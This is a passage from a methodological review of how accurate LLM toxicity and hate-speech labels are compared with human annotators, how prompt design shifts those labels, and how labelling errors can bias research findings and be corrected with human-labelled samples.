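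To distinguish model error from real ambiguity, researchers can match the LLM's flag rate to the human one, then compare its flags on settled comments, where annotators agree, with and without a feature suspected of causing bias. In a similar check, Yue and Vance's LLMs remain biased against comments with many second-person words at matched flag rates, which suggests model error. Many of Haiku's errors at its usual threshold also fall on settled comments. No annotator voted toxic on 73% of the non-toxic comments, and Haiku flags at least 8.3% of that group. Since Haiku flags 18.8% of all non-toxic comments, the group accounts for at least 32% of its false positives.

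GPT-4o's good result doesn't rule out such a bias, because the table averages over all kinds of tweets. The model could flag one dialect too often and another too rarely and still match the raters overall. Researchers should run the test separately for each feature that matters to their study, such as dialect, target group or position in a thread. They need the individual votes for this, and preferably more than four raters per comment, since a small panel can be unanimous by chance. They should also compare error rates instead of counts, because harmless comments usually far outnumber toxic ones.

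## Can a better definition or prompt close the gap?

Rewriting the prompt can bring an LLM's labels closer to human ones only if the model labels comments by the definition in the prompt. But an LLM's training data contain many discussions and examples of toxicity, so the model may have learned its own concept of toxicity and keep applying it whatever definition the prompt gives.

### Does the model's own definition matter?

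Casanova and colleagues tested this hypothesis on nine LLMs, the newest from early 2025, and six toxicity datasets with different definitions. They asked each model to describe in its own words what each dataset's label, such as "toxic", means. Six sentence encoders, programs that give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, then turned the model's description and the dataset's definition into vectors. The model's definition familiarity for that dataset is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, averaged over the six encoders.

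Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, definition familiarity correlated with accuracy at 0.74 when the prompt gave only the name of the task. Much of this correlation comes from differences between datasets. Average familiarity was 0.80 and accuracy 90% on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, compared with 0.46 and 71% on a Jigsaw collection of forum comments. Jigsaw's definition is also a single sentence, which may make it less similar to a long description. To remove such differences, the researchers used a partial correlation, which in effect compares models only with other models on the same dataset. The partial correlation was 0.41 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.62).

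A model whose own description is closer to a dataset's definition tends to label that dataset better, but this accounts for only about a sixth of the differences between models (the partial correlation is 0.41, and 0.41² = 0.17). Memorising the comments doesn't seem to explain the link. When the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each text and asked them to continue it, models that reproduced the rest more closely were, if anything, slightly less accurate. General ability might explain the link, since a better model could both write a better description and label more accurately. The partial correlation doesn't rule this out, because it corrects for the dataset but not for the model.

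The model's own description still predicted its accuracy, with a correlation of 0.53, when the prompt included the dataset's definition and four labelled examples. This suggests that the definition did not simply replace the model's own concept.

### How many errors does a better prompt fix?

Adding the right definition raised average accuracy over the nine models only a little, from 80.3% to 82.0%. Four labelled examples alone raised it to 81.5%, and the examples plus the definition raised it to 81.6%. A program that chose the examples automatically did no better, and it lowered the accuracy of the smallest Llama model from 76.7% to 72.3%.

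A small change in accuracy can hide many changed labels, so Casanova and colleagues also measured two rates:

rescue rate = errors that the new prompt corrects ÷ all initial errors

corruption rate = correct labels that the new prompt makes wrong ÷ all initially correct labels

Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments, 800 correctly and 200 wrongly, and a researcher tries two new prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
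| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue rate | 35% | 50% |
| Errors corrected, out of 200 | 70 | 100 |
| Corruption rate | 5% | 15% |
| Correct labels made wrong, out of 800 | 40 | 120 |
| Accuracy afterwards | 83% | 78% |

Prompt B has the higher rescue rate but makes the labels less accurate overall, because the model started with four times as many correct labels as errors. With that ratio, a prompt raises accuracy only if its corruption rate is less than a quarter of its rescue rate. A rescue rate also means little by itself when there are only two labels, since a program that flipped 35% of labels at random would correct 35% of the errors.

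The models' overall rescue rate was 34.8%, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B. This average appears to cover eight prompts per error, five of which contained a definition from another dataset, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the right definition. The highest rescue rate for a single definition was 73.7%, for Mistral Small with a definition of hate speech from the Twitter dataset, but the corruption rate was 21.0%. On the 1,000 comments above, those two rates would correct 147 labels and introduce 168 new errors.

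The models' high-confidence errors were the hardest to correct. Prompts corrected 51.8% of errors with a stated confidence between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those above 90. The researchers also tried correcting six of the models in three steps, adding examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. This corrected 18.7% of the errors overall and 8.5% of the high-confidence ones. Each step included the model's previous answers, which may have made it more likely to repeat them.

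Some of the remaining errors may be due to the gold labels rather than the models. Some gold labels are mistakes, and others reflect narrow majorities that a model can't infer from any definition. A confident "error" that persists under every prompt could come from a bias in the model or a bad gold label, and the rescue rate doesn't distinguish the two.

The definition also seems to have changed where the models drew the line more than how they ranked comments. AUC, the chance that a labeller scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, averaged 0.868 with the task name alone and 0.864 with the definition. (Mistral 7B caused the drop. The average for the other eight models rose by about 0.004.)

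### What happens when the definition is wrong?

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from the wrong datasets to test how far a definition could steer them. The table runs from the narrowest definitions, which require an attack on someone's identity, to the broadest, which include rudeness or sarcasm. The shift is how much the models' flag rate rose or fell.

| Definition in the prompt | Shift in flag rate (points) | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
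| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dataset's own | reference | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech (Twitter) | −12.1 | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech (Fox News comments) | −7.2 | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| Toxicity (GameTox, game chat) | +0.5 | 79.6% | 86.5% |
| Offensive language (OLID, tweets) | +5.1 | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| General toxicity (Jigsaw) | +8.8 | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity (CONDA, game chat) | +13.1 | 76.4% | 88.5% |

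The models flagged fewer comments under narrow definitions and more under broad ones. But their stated confidence hardly changed, so a researcher who pasted in the wrong definition could not detect the mistake from it. This may be because the stated confidence reflects how well a comment fits the definition in the prompt, not whether the researcher chose the right definition.

The Fox News definition appears to give higher accuracy than the datasets' own definitions, and the researchers suggest that some definitions from other datasets fit a model's own concept better. But the comparison is uneven because each average leaves out the dataset that the definition came from. The Fox News comments are among the hardest to label, so leaving them out raises the Fox News definition's average. Comparing definitions on the same comments is fairer. On the Fox News comments, six models averaged 78.4%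 accuracy with the Twitter definition of hate speech and 61.6% with the definition of gaming toxicity. Choosing a different model changed accuracy by about 5 points on average, so the definition can affect accuracy more than the model does.

A model that flags fewer comments under a narrow definition is not necessarily applying that definition. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four LLMs one test at a time: whether a text has offensive wording, whether its author has harmful intent, or whether it contains usable instructions for causing harm. On Civil Comments posts, GPT-5.2 flagged 94% of those with offensive wording, but it also flagged so many others that it classified only 63% of all posts correctly. The models were told to ignore mild, joking or quoted bad language, but often flagged it anyway.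 On the harmful intent test, GPT-5.2 flagged only 33% of the posts it should have.

The models also confused the tests with each other. Llama 3.1 70B labelled the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" as containing usable instructions, although it is only a request for them. In this study, GPT-4.1 scored six features of each text, and fixed rules turned the scores into reference labels. In a check on 200 texts, the majority of five people agreed with these labels 82% of the time on wording and 84% on intent. Some of GPT-5.2's apparent errors are therefore probably errors in the reference labels, but too few to explain the difference between its results on the two tests.

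### Question order and batches

Even when the definitions stay the same, the layout of the task can change the labels. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, label 3,000 of Davidson and colleagues' tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They used twelve versions of the task and ran each three times. The table shows how much each design choice changed the flag rate, averaged over the models.

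| Change to the task | Offensive language (points) | Hate speech (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions in one request, offensive language first | +2.7 | +2.3 |
| Both questions in one request, hate speech first | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| Six tweets per request instead of one | −5.9 | +1.8 |
| Asking for a confidence score too | +2.3 | −1.0 |

A model's labels barely changed when the researchers repeated the same version of the prompt (median kappa 0.91), but agreement dropped to 0.76 when they switched versions. Consistent labels from one prompt therefore don't show that another reasonable prompt would give the same labels. The share of the same tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the version.

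The order of questions matters in longer surveys too. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of eight of the ten questions in their hate speech survey, four models flagged significantly less, with odds ratios from 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 to 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B. If a model had been equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, its chance of choosing the more hateful one would fall from 50% to 43% with an odds ratio of 1.31, and to 35% with 1.84. The general hate speech question stayed last, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model answers it first.

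Sachdeva and Boudol also tried asking one question per request. Most models' severity changed by less than 0.2 logits, and Claude Opus 4.6's didn't change. The exception was MiniMax, whose odds of choosing the more hateful answer nearly doubled.

Putting several comments in one request saves money, but the effect on the labels is hard to predict. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, batches of six led three models to label more tweets as hate speech and four to label fewer, so a correction that works for one model could make another worse. Batching also lowered the models' stated confidence about offensive language in the same tweets by 6.6 points on average.

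Layout also affects how people label. Human raters had labelled these 3,000 tweets under five versions of the task, and their flag rates had a standard deviation across versions of 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. For the LLMs, the figures were 4.6 and 5.1 points across the six versions without confidence scores. People and LLMs didn't get identical versions, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Asking both questions together made people flag about 6 points fewer tweets as offensive but made LLMs flag slightly more, so piloting a questionnaire on people is a poor guide to how a model will respond to it.

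### One broad question or two narrow ones

A broad question such as "is this comment anti-immigrant?" makes the labeller decide several things at once. The German TikTok study *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* instead asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes.

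GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of nearly 26,000 comments when asked the single question and 21.8% when asked two. The rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points under the videos of every party in the study. On the 1,200 comments with several human labels, the model's agreement with the majority rose from 77.3% to 84.4%, mostly because it wrongly flagged fewer comments. Its flag rate fell most on some of the topics it had over-flagged, such as welfare and economic competition, where it dropped from 62% to 34%.

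Splitting the question may not deserve all the credit, because the two prompts differed in other ways:

- The single-question prompt was in English and counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant. The second question in the split prompt was in German and asked about the portrayal of immigrants themselves, which is narrower.
- The split prompt also asked for a one-sentence reason for each answer.
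- The human labels came from the same two questions, so they naturally suited the split prompt better.

The split prompt worked better for some models than others. Qwen3.5, a large open model, still flagged 30.6% of the comments with it. An expert who relabelled 120 comments disagreed with Qwen on 29 of them, and in 26 of those cases Qwen had flagged a comment that the expert considered acceptable. Several of the expert's notes describe comments that supported stricter immigration policy but didn't demean anyone, which is the distinction the second question was meant to capture. GPT-5.2 over-flagged comments about border control under both prompts.

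### Showing the parent comment

A reply can look hostile on its own but harmless next to the comment it answers, so showing the parent comment might reduce false positives. The new raters who saw parent comments called far fewer replies toxic than the original raters had.

Showing Claude Haiku 5.5 the parent comment made one bias worse. Yue and Vance measured how the flag rate changes as replies get deeper in a thread. Without the parent comment, Haiku's rate rose by 1.29 percentage points more per level than the crowd's did. With it, the difference grew to 1.59 points. The crowd didn't see the parent comments, so this second comparison is slightly uneven, but the raters who did see them didn't flag deeper replies more often either.

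Removing "you" also helped less when Haiku was given the parent comment. Without the parent, rewriting second-person words in the third person removed two thirds of the excess rise across the sample. When the parent was included, Yue and Vance rewrote both comments if either addressed someone, and this removed only a quarter of the excess among those replies. Most of the excess that remains with context must therefore have another cause, perhaps the disagreement between the two comments.

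### Letters or a rating from 0 to 100

A rating from 0 to 100 gives a researcher many more possible cutoffs than Haiku's lettered answers do, but the researcher still has to choose one. Yue and Vance could match the crowd's flag rate only because they already had the crowd's labels.

At that matched cut, the ratings reduced Haiku's bias against deep replies but did not remove it. In the 5% sample, its flag rate rose by 0.39 points more per level of reply depth than the crowd's, compared with 1.19 for its lettered answers. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings was 0.49. Four of the five open models, whose scores were the probabilities of the toxic answers, had smaller gaps, of 0.18 to 0.26, although the Claude ratings agreed more closely with the crowd overall.

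In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, simply asking for a confidence score as well as a label also changed the flag rates by 1 to 2 points. Researchers who want confidence scores should therefore ask for them in the validation run too.

### Would a clearer codebook help?

The best evidence for better instructions is the codebook that Nakamura and colleagues rewrote, which raised agreement for both people and most recent LLMs. The TikTok study also suggests that better instructions help people. In its pilot, ten crowd workers answered the single question and barely agreed (Fleiss' kappa 0.18). In the main study, six workers answered two questions, and their agreement was between 0.43 and 0.49 (Krippendorff's alpha). These were different workers, though, and the researchers had already excluded one candidate for disagreeing with the rest too often.

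The two experiments changed different things, which may explain why Casanova and colleagues found only small gains. Nakamura and colleagues' coders relabelled the texts under the new codebook, so the human labels became clearer along with the instructions. Casanova and colleagues gave models an existing definition and scored them against labels that people had already produced. If those people had applied the definition loosely or inconsistently, a model that followed it closely would gain little.

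Clearer instructions should help most when the researcher writes them before collecting the human labels and gives the same version to people and models. They can settle questions such as whether criticism of immigration policy counts as hostility to immigrants. They are less likely to stop a model from reacting to particular words. Haiku had the Civil Comments raters' definitions when it flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", and nothing in those definitions makes that sentence toxic.

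Researchers who use an existing dataset such as Civil Comments can rewrite the model's prompt, but they can't change how the human raters voted. A more precise definition of toxicity in the prompt could make the model's labels more sensible and still lower their agreement with the gold labels, because the raters never saw that definition.

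## What do the gaps do to research findings?

Researchers usually label comments to compare them, for example to find out whether replies are more toxic than the comments that open a thread. The effect of a labeller's errors on such a comparison depends on which comments are mislabelled as well as how many.

Suppose 10% of the comments on forum A are toxic and 20% on forum B. An LLM catches 80% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 8% of the others, on both forums. It flags 15.2% of the comments on A and 22.4% on B, so the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.2, but B still looks more toxic. Now suppose the LLM wrongly flags 20% of the non-toxic comments on A, perhaps because people there address each other as "you" more often. It then flags 26% of the comments on A, and A looks more toxic than B.

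In a simple comparison like this, evenly spread errors can only shrink a difference, as long as the labeller flags toxic comments more often than others. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* explains why many researchers are wrong to conclude that labelling errors make findings too cautious at worst. In a regression with several explanatory variables, even random errors can exaggerate a result, and errors correlated with one of those variables can bias it in any direction. The paper's example uses Perspective, which agreed with the human labels on 92% of news comments but wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. A regression using Perspective's labels linked likes to slightly lower toxicity, but the same regression using human labels found no such link.

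*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that a researcher who picks an LLM therefore also picks its pattern of errors. These patterns differ between models, so a team that switches models halfway through a project could reverse its own conclusion, as *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes.

### Separating the two kinds of error

Yue and Vance give an exact formula for how a labeller's errors change a result. It applies to any result that is a weighted sum of labels, such as the slope of toxicity on reply depth. (An opening comment has depth 0, a reply to it has depth 1, and so on.) Slightly rearranged, the formula is:

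L(Y) = (TPR − FPR) × L(Z) + S_FP + S_TP

- L(Z) is the result with the human labels, and L(Y) is the result with the LLM's flags.
- TPR and FPR are the LLM's overall true-positive and false-positive rates. Evenly spread errors shrink the result by the factor TPR − FPR, which was 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72 in the first comparison of the two forums.
- S_FP = Σ w × (Y − FPR), summed over the gold-non-toxic comments. Y is 1 if the LLM flags the comment and 0 if not, and w is the comment's weight in the result. For the depth slope, comments deeper than average have positive weights and shallower ones have negative weights. S_FP is therefore positive when the false-positive rate rises with depth.
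- S_TP = Σ w × (Y − TPR), summed over the gold-toxic comments. It is positive when the LLM catches a larger share of the toxic comments deep in threads.

If the errors have nothing to do with depth, S_FP and S_TP are zero on average, and only the shrinking remains.

In Yue and Vance's example, a small change in a labeller's error rate creates a false trend. At every depth from 0 to 6, 10% of comments are toxic, and each depth has the same number of comments. The labeller finds 80% of the toxic comments at every depth. It wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic comments at depth 0, and one percentage point more at each further level. The table gives the results as shares of all comments at that depth.

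| Reply depth | Toxic comments | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flag rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 10% | 8% | 8.1% | 16.1% |
| 6 | 10% | 8% | 9.9% | 17.9% |

In the labeller's output, toxicity rises by 0.9 points per level, although it doesn't actually rise. The human slope is zero and the true-positive rate is constant, so the whole rise comes from S_FP. The labeller's kappa is 0.58, well above the 0.43 of a single crowd rater on Civil Comments, so the labeller would probably pass a routine validation.

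### Does toxicity rise with reply depth?

The same thing happens with real comments. In the 1.25 million news comments that Yue and Vance study, toxicity falls by 0.12 points per level of reply under the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points under Claude Haiku 5.5's. A researcher using Haiku's labels would conclude that comments get more toxic deeper in a thread.

By the formula, the rise comes mostly from false positives that increase with depth. Haiku's TPR − FPR is about 0.46, so errors spread evenly across depths would have turned the crowd's −0.12 into −0.06. The increase in false positives adds about 0.95, and a similar but smaller increase in true positives adds about 0.04.

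Haiku over-flags comments that contain "you", which is more common in replies than in opening comments. Among non-toxic comments, the share with a second-person word rises from 23% at the top of a thread to 61% six or more replies down. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's slope was almost the same as the crowd's.

Prompting did not solve the problem. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the false rise by 0.26 points per level, and letting it reason at length before answering increased it by 0.83.

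Other labellers distort the trend differently. IMSYPP, the hate speech classifier, flags shallow comments too often, and its labels show a fall of 0.81 points per level, almost seven times the fall in the crowd's labels. On the Gab conversations, the gold labels show hate speech falling by 1.95 points per level, but Haiku's hate speech labels show a fall of only 1.01. Its toxicity labels show a slight rise of 0.24, so a study that used them to measure hate speech would miss the fall.

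A larger sample makes a false trend more convincing. Yue and Vance repeatedly drew samples of articles and tested whether toxicity rose significantly, fell significantly or did neither. The table shows how often the result based on a labeller's labels differed from the result based on the gold labels.

| Comments in the sample | Haiku differs | Haiku reports the opposite trend | One human rater differs |
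| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 70% | 7% | 18% |
| 20,000 | 93% | 11% | 15% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 35% | 29% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 48% | 37% |

The human labels show a significant trend in only 48% of the largest samples, and Haiku's labels show the opposite trend in nearly all of those. The single rater's labels never show the opposite trend.

### Are longer threads more toxic?

Using Perspective scores, Avalle and colleagues reported in 2024 that longer conversations are more toxic on eight platforms. Yue and Vance found that each time a thread doubles in length, its toxic share rises by 0.15 points under the crowd's labels and by 1.93 points under Haiku's, nearly 13 times as much.

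Some of this excess comes from Haiku's high flag rate. Longer threads contain more borderline comments, so any labeller that flags readily will find a steeper rise. When the human threshold is lowered to match Haiku's flag rate, the crowd's rise is 0.71 points per doubling, which leaves 1.22 points that are not due to the flag rate.

The threshold also matters when the unit of analysis is an article's whole comment section. Avalle and colleagues had checked their results with two other classifiers, Detoxify and IMSYPP. At the classifiers' usual thresholds, the rises are 0.15 and 1.58 points per doubling. When Yue and Vance adjusted the thresholds so that both classifiers flagged as many comments as the crowd, the rises were 0.32 and 0.34, compared with 0.32 for the crowd. For these classifiers, the direction of the finding stayed the same, but its size depended on the threshold, which many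 studies don't report.

### Does toxicity spread from comment to reply?

Researchers often describe toxicity as contagious because toxic comments tend to get toxic replies. The reply risk ratio measures this:

risk ratio = share of replies to toxic comments that are toxic ÷ share of replies to non-toxic comments that are toxic

The contagion ratio is 2.39 under the crowd's labels and 1.80 under Haiku's, so Haiku understates the pattern here, again because of its flag rate. If the crowd's votes are used to produce as many flags as Haiku does, the ratio is only 1.60, so Haiku shows slightly more contagion than people would at the same flag rate.

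The human figure itself drops from 2.39 to 1.63 when one randomly chosen rater labels each comment, because random disagreement weakens the measured link between a comment and its reply. Detoxify gives 3.44 at a threshold of 0.6. If a long-running study replaced Detoxify with Haiku, measured contagion would drop sharply even if people's behaviour hadn't changed.

On the replies that new raters judged with the parent comment in view, showing the parent raises the human risk ratio from 2.48 to 3.36 but lowers Haiku's from 1.46 to 1.24. This may be partly a contrast effect, in which a toxic parent makes the reply seem milder. Across the news comments, Haiku with the parent in view catches 73% of toxic replies to civil comments but 69% of toxic replies to toxic ones. Without the parent, it catches slightly more of the toxic replies to toxic comments.

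### What a kappa of 0.9 leaves open

Kappa depends only on how many flags are right and wrong, not on where in the threads the wrong ones are. Yue and Vance use this to calculate the most extreme slopes that a labeller with a given kappa could produce.

A labeller that has a kappa of 0.9 and calls as many news comments toxic as the crowd does mislabels only about 14 comments in 1,000, half of them misses and half wrong flags. If all the wrong flags are on the deepest comments and all the misses are on the shallowest, toxicity seems to rise by 1.65 points per level of depth. If the errors are the other way round, it seems to fall by 1.30. Any slope between these two is possible, and the crowd's is −0.12. With a kappa of 0.5, the range is −3.02 to +7.12.

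These are worst cases, and real errors are rarely distributed in such a damaging way. Across all the labellers Yue and Vance tested, a higher kappa tended to go with a smaller distortion of the depth slope on six of seven sets of comments. Labellers with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed the direction of a result or made one significant when the human labels did not. But no LLM setting reached a kappa above 0.33 on the news comments.

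Kappa is less reliable for choosing between LLMs. At matched flag rates, Haiku's 0–100 ratings agree with the crowd better than Gemma 3 27B's labels do (kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). Yet toxicity falls with depth under both the crowd's labels and Gemma's, and rises under Haiku's ratings. Choosing a prompt by kappa has the same problem. Of four prompts for Haiku, the one with eight labelled examples agreed best with the gold labels. It raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but also increased the false rise in toxicity by 0.29 points per level.

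### Why correcting for error rates can backfire

A researcher who knows a labeller's error rates can try to undo the shrinking by dividing the measured difference by TPR − FPR. For the two forums, dividing 7.2 points by 0.72 gives the true difference of 10 points if the labeller's error rates are the same in both.

When the errors follow the thing being studied, the division enlarges them too:

L(Y) ÷ (TPR − FPR) = L(Z) + (S_FP + S_TP) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

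In the example where toxicity is 10% at every depth, the correction increases the false rise from 0.9 points to 1.25. It also increases the rise in Haiku's labels from 0.93 points per level to 2.02, which is even further from the slight fall in the crowd's labels.

Yue and Vance simulated the correction, and a similar one for risk ratios, for every combination of labeller, corpus and finding they had. In each simulated study, they estimated the error rates from 2,000 human labels. The correction moved the result further from the result from human labels in 56% of the combinations where they could calculate it. The next section covers methods that avoid this problem by using human labels to correct the finding itself.

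### Which party has the most hostile comments?

Studies also use toxicity labels to compare communities. Fourteen of the news sites in Yue and Vance's corpus have at least 1,000 comments each. The crowd's labels show a clear difference in toxicity between the two sites in 74 pairs, and Haiku ranks 16 of those pairs in the opposite order.

The German TikTok study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, allows a similar comparison of political parties. The table shows the share of comments labelled anti-immigrant under each party's videos, for the same 5,000 comments about immigration. GPT-5.2 has two columns, one for each prompt.

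| Party | Comments | Crowd | GPT-5.2, two questions | GPT-5.2, one question | Qwen3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 1,435 | 24.3% | 31.7% | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| AfD (far right) | 1,792 | 23.3% | 28.1% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 844 | 21.6% | 29.0% | 43.2% | 38.2% |
| Die Linke (left) | 622 | 20.7% | 22.8% | 34.1% | 31.4% |
| Greens | 229 | 19.2% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 28.9% |
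| FDP (liberal) | 78 | 25.6% | 32.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% |

The crowd's labels put the AfD's comment section above the SPD's, and both models reverse the order. The crowd's difference is under two points, so this reversal matters less than the wider gap between the CDU/CSU and the Greens, which is 5 points in the crowd's labels and 13 to 17 in the LLM labels. Errors made at the same rate for every party could only have narrowed that gap, so the models' error rates must differ between the parties. Topics may explain some of this. The researchers suggest that CDU/CSU videos are often about migration policy, and the models tend to mislabel criticism of policy as hostility to immigrants.

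The crowd's figures also have weaknesses. Most of the 5,000 comments had only one human rater, and the raters differed widely in how often they called a comment anti-immigrant. The researchers also oversampled comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged, which raises the rates for every party. But the crowd and the models labelled the same comments, so neither point easily explains why the gaps grow.

### Training classifiers on each set of labels

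Many projects use an LLM to label training data for a smaller classifier, which then labels everything else cheaply. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* trained four small language models on crowd labels and on LLM labels, and tested them on comments that several people had rated. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of two F1 scores, one for anti-immigrant comments and one for all other comments. The ranges span the scores of the four classifiers.

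| Source of training labels | Training comments | Macro-F1 | Wrong flags per miss, average | Errors made with over 90% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd | 3,800 | 0.73–0.74 | 2.1 | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | nearly 25,000 | 0.72–0.77 | 2.2 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | nearly 25,000 | 0.72–0.75 | 3.2 | 21–39% |

The larger set of GPT-5.2 labels produced better classifiers than the crowd labels for three of the four language models, and cost $28 compared with $316. GPT-5.2's labels for the same 3,800 comments did about as well as the crowd's, so quantity alone doesn't explain its results. Only one crowd worker labelled each of those comments, so a panel of raters might have produced better training data, at a higher price.

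The classifiers trained on LLM labels were more confident when they were wrong. If a platform sent only doubtful cases to human moderators, more of the errors would therefore never reach them. The classifiers also inherited the LLMs' over-flagging of comments about border control. This barely changes F1, but it would badly affect a study of attitudes to that topic.

### How often does the choice of model or prompt change a conclusion?

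The broadest evidence comes from outside toxicity research. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 LLMs label texts for 37 social science tasks, three of them about hate speech, with five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one drawn from the human labels.

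On average, the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. (The average gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.) For GPT-4o, the best of the 18:

- When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26% of cases.
- When the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.
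- When both sets of labels showed a difference in the same direction, GPT-4o's estimate of its size was off by an average of 41%.

The measure is strict, because it treats p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as opposite conclusions. Wrong conclusions were most common near that border, where the risk of a false finding approached 70%. A second team of human labellers would also sometimes reach a different conclusion, but the study does not measure how often. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

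High accuracy gave only weak protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to them half the time. For several models and tasks, LLM labels distorted findings more than labels with the same F1 and randomly placed errors. Yue and Vance's formula predicts this when errors vary with the groups that a researcher compares. Baumann and colleagues also found no link between how well people agreed on a task and how often LLM labels led to the wrong answer, so high human agreement is no reason to skip the check.

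A dishonest researcher could exploit this variation by trying several models and prompts and reporting only the one that gives the desired result. At least one combination of the 18 models and their prompts produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and at least one reversed a real difference in 68% of cases. With only the seven best models, the false-difference rate was still 70%. An honest researcher who tries a few prompts and keeps the one whose results look most sensible runs a similar but smaller risk.

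Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, likewise found on three datasets that the choice of labelling method can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. They also warn against trusting results just because they are stable. A model that gives nearly the same labels every time will produce nearly the same coefficient every time, even if it is wrong.

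## How can LLM labels be used soundly in moderation research?

The evidence needed to justify using an LLM labeller depends on what its labels are for. If moderators use it to decide which comments to read first, it only has to score toxic comments higher than most others. Researchers measuring how toxic a forum is, or whether toxicity rises in long threads, need human labels to correct the LLM's errors, because even a high kappa doesn't rule out a false finding.

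### Correcting an estimate with a human-labelled sample

The simplest correction uses human labels for a random sample of the corpus:

corrected share = LLM share in the whole corpus + (human share − LLM share) in the sample

Suppose an LLM flags 22% of a forum's 10,000 comments as toxic, and a researcher has people label a random sample of 500 from the full 10,000. In this sample, the LLM flags 23% and people call 8.4% toxic, so the LLM's share is 14.6 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate for the whole forum is 22 − 14.6 = 7.4%. This is below 8.4% because the LLM flags a larger share of the sample than of the whole forum, which suggests that the sample happens to be slightly more toxic.

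The comments that people label have to be a random sample, because the LLM's errors on one topic may differ from its errors on others. The correction estimates how the human raters would have labelled the whole corpus, so it doesn't remove any bias they have.

The correction removes the LLM's bias, but the corrected estimate can be noisier than one from the human labels alone. Suppose the LLM flags 27 of the 42 toxic comments in the sample and 88 of the other 458, which is about how often Claude Haiku 5.5 makes each kind of error on news comments. The corrected share then has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for the 8.4% from the human labels. In this case the researcher would do better to use only the human labels.

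### Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) extends this correction to other results, such as regression coefficients. Wang and Li write the main step as a new value for each comment:

corrected value = LLM label + (human label − LLM label) ÷ sampling probability

The second term applies only to comments that people labelled. In the example, each comment had a 5% chance of entering the sample, so each correction counts 20 times. A comment that the LLM flagged and people found acceptable gets 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.05 = −19. This value is not meaningful for a single comment, but the average over all 10,000 is 7.4%. The researcher can then run a regression on the corrected values, for example to compare platforms. A later version, PPI++, gives the LLM's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

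Design-based supervised learning (DSL) first uses the human sample to predict how likely people are to call a comment toxic, given its LLM label. In the example, people called 23% of the flagged comments and 4% of the unflagged comments toxic. DSL puts these predictions into the formula in place of the LLM's ones and zeros. The estimate becomes about 8.2%, with a margin of 2.3 points. This is slightly more precise than using the human labels alone, but the 10,000 LLM labels add only about as much precision as 50 more human labels would. A better labeller would add more, and the predictions can also use other information, such as the platform. Researchers fit the prediction model for each comment on other comments, so that a comment's human label doesn't influence its own prediction.

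Wang and Li found the same pattern in real data. They took 2,974 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, used human labels for only 300 of them, and estimated how hate speech labels on Twitter and YouTube differ from those on Reddit. They repeated this 2,000 times with different samples. The table shows the typical error of the estimates (root mean squared error, in percentage points). Human labels alone gave an error of 5.23.

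| Model | PPI, single label | PPI, probabilities | DSL, single label | DSL, probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.99 | 5.78 | 4.86 | 4.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.67 | 4.84 | 4.81 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.25 | 5.62 | 4.81 | 4.78 |

With single labels, plain PPI (without the adjustable weight of PPI++) did worse than the human labels alone for all three models, while DSL did better. DSL's best result, 4.66, is about what 80 more human labels would have achieved.

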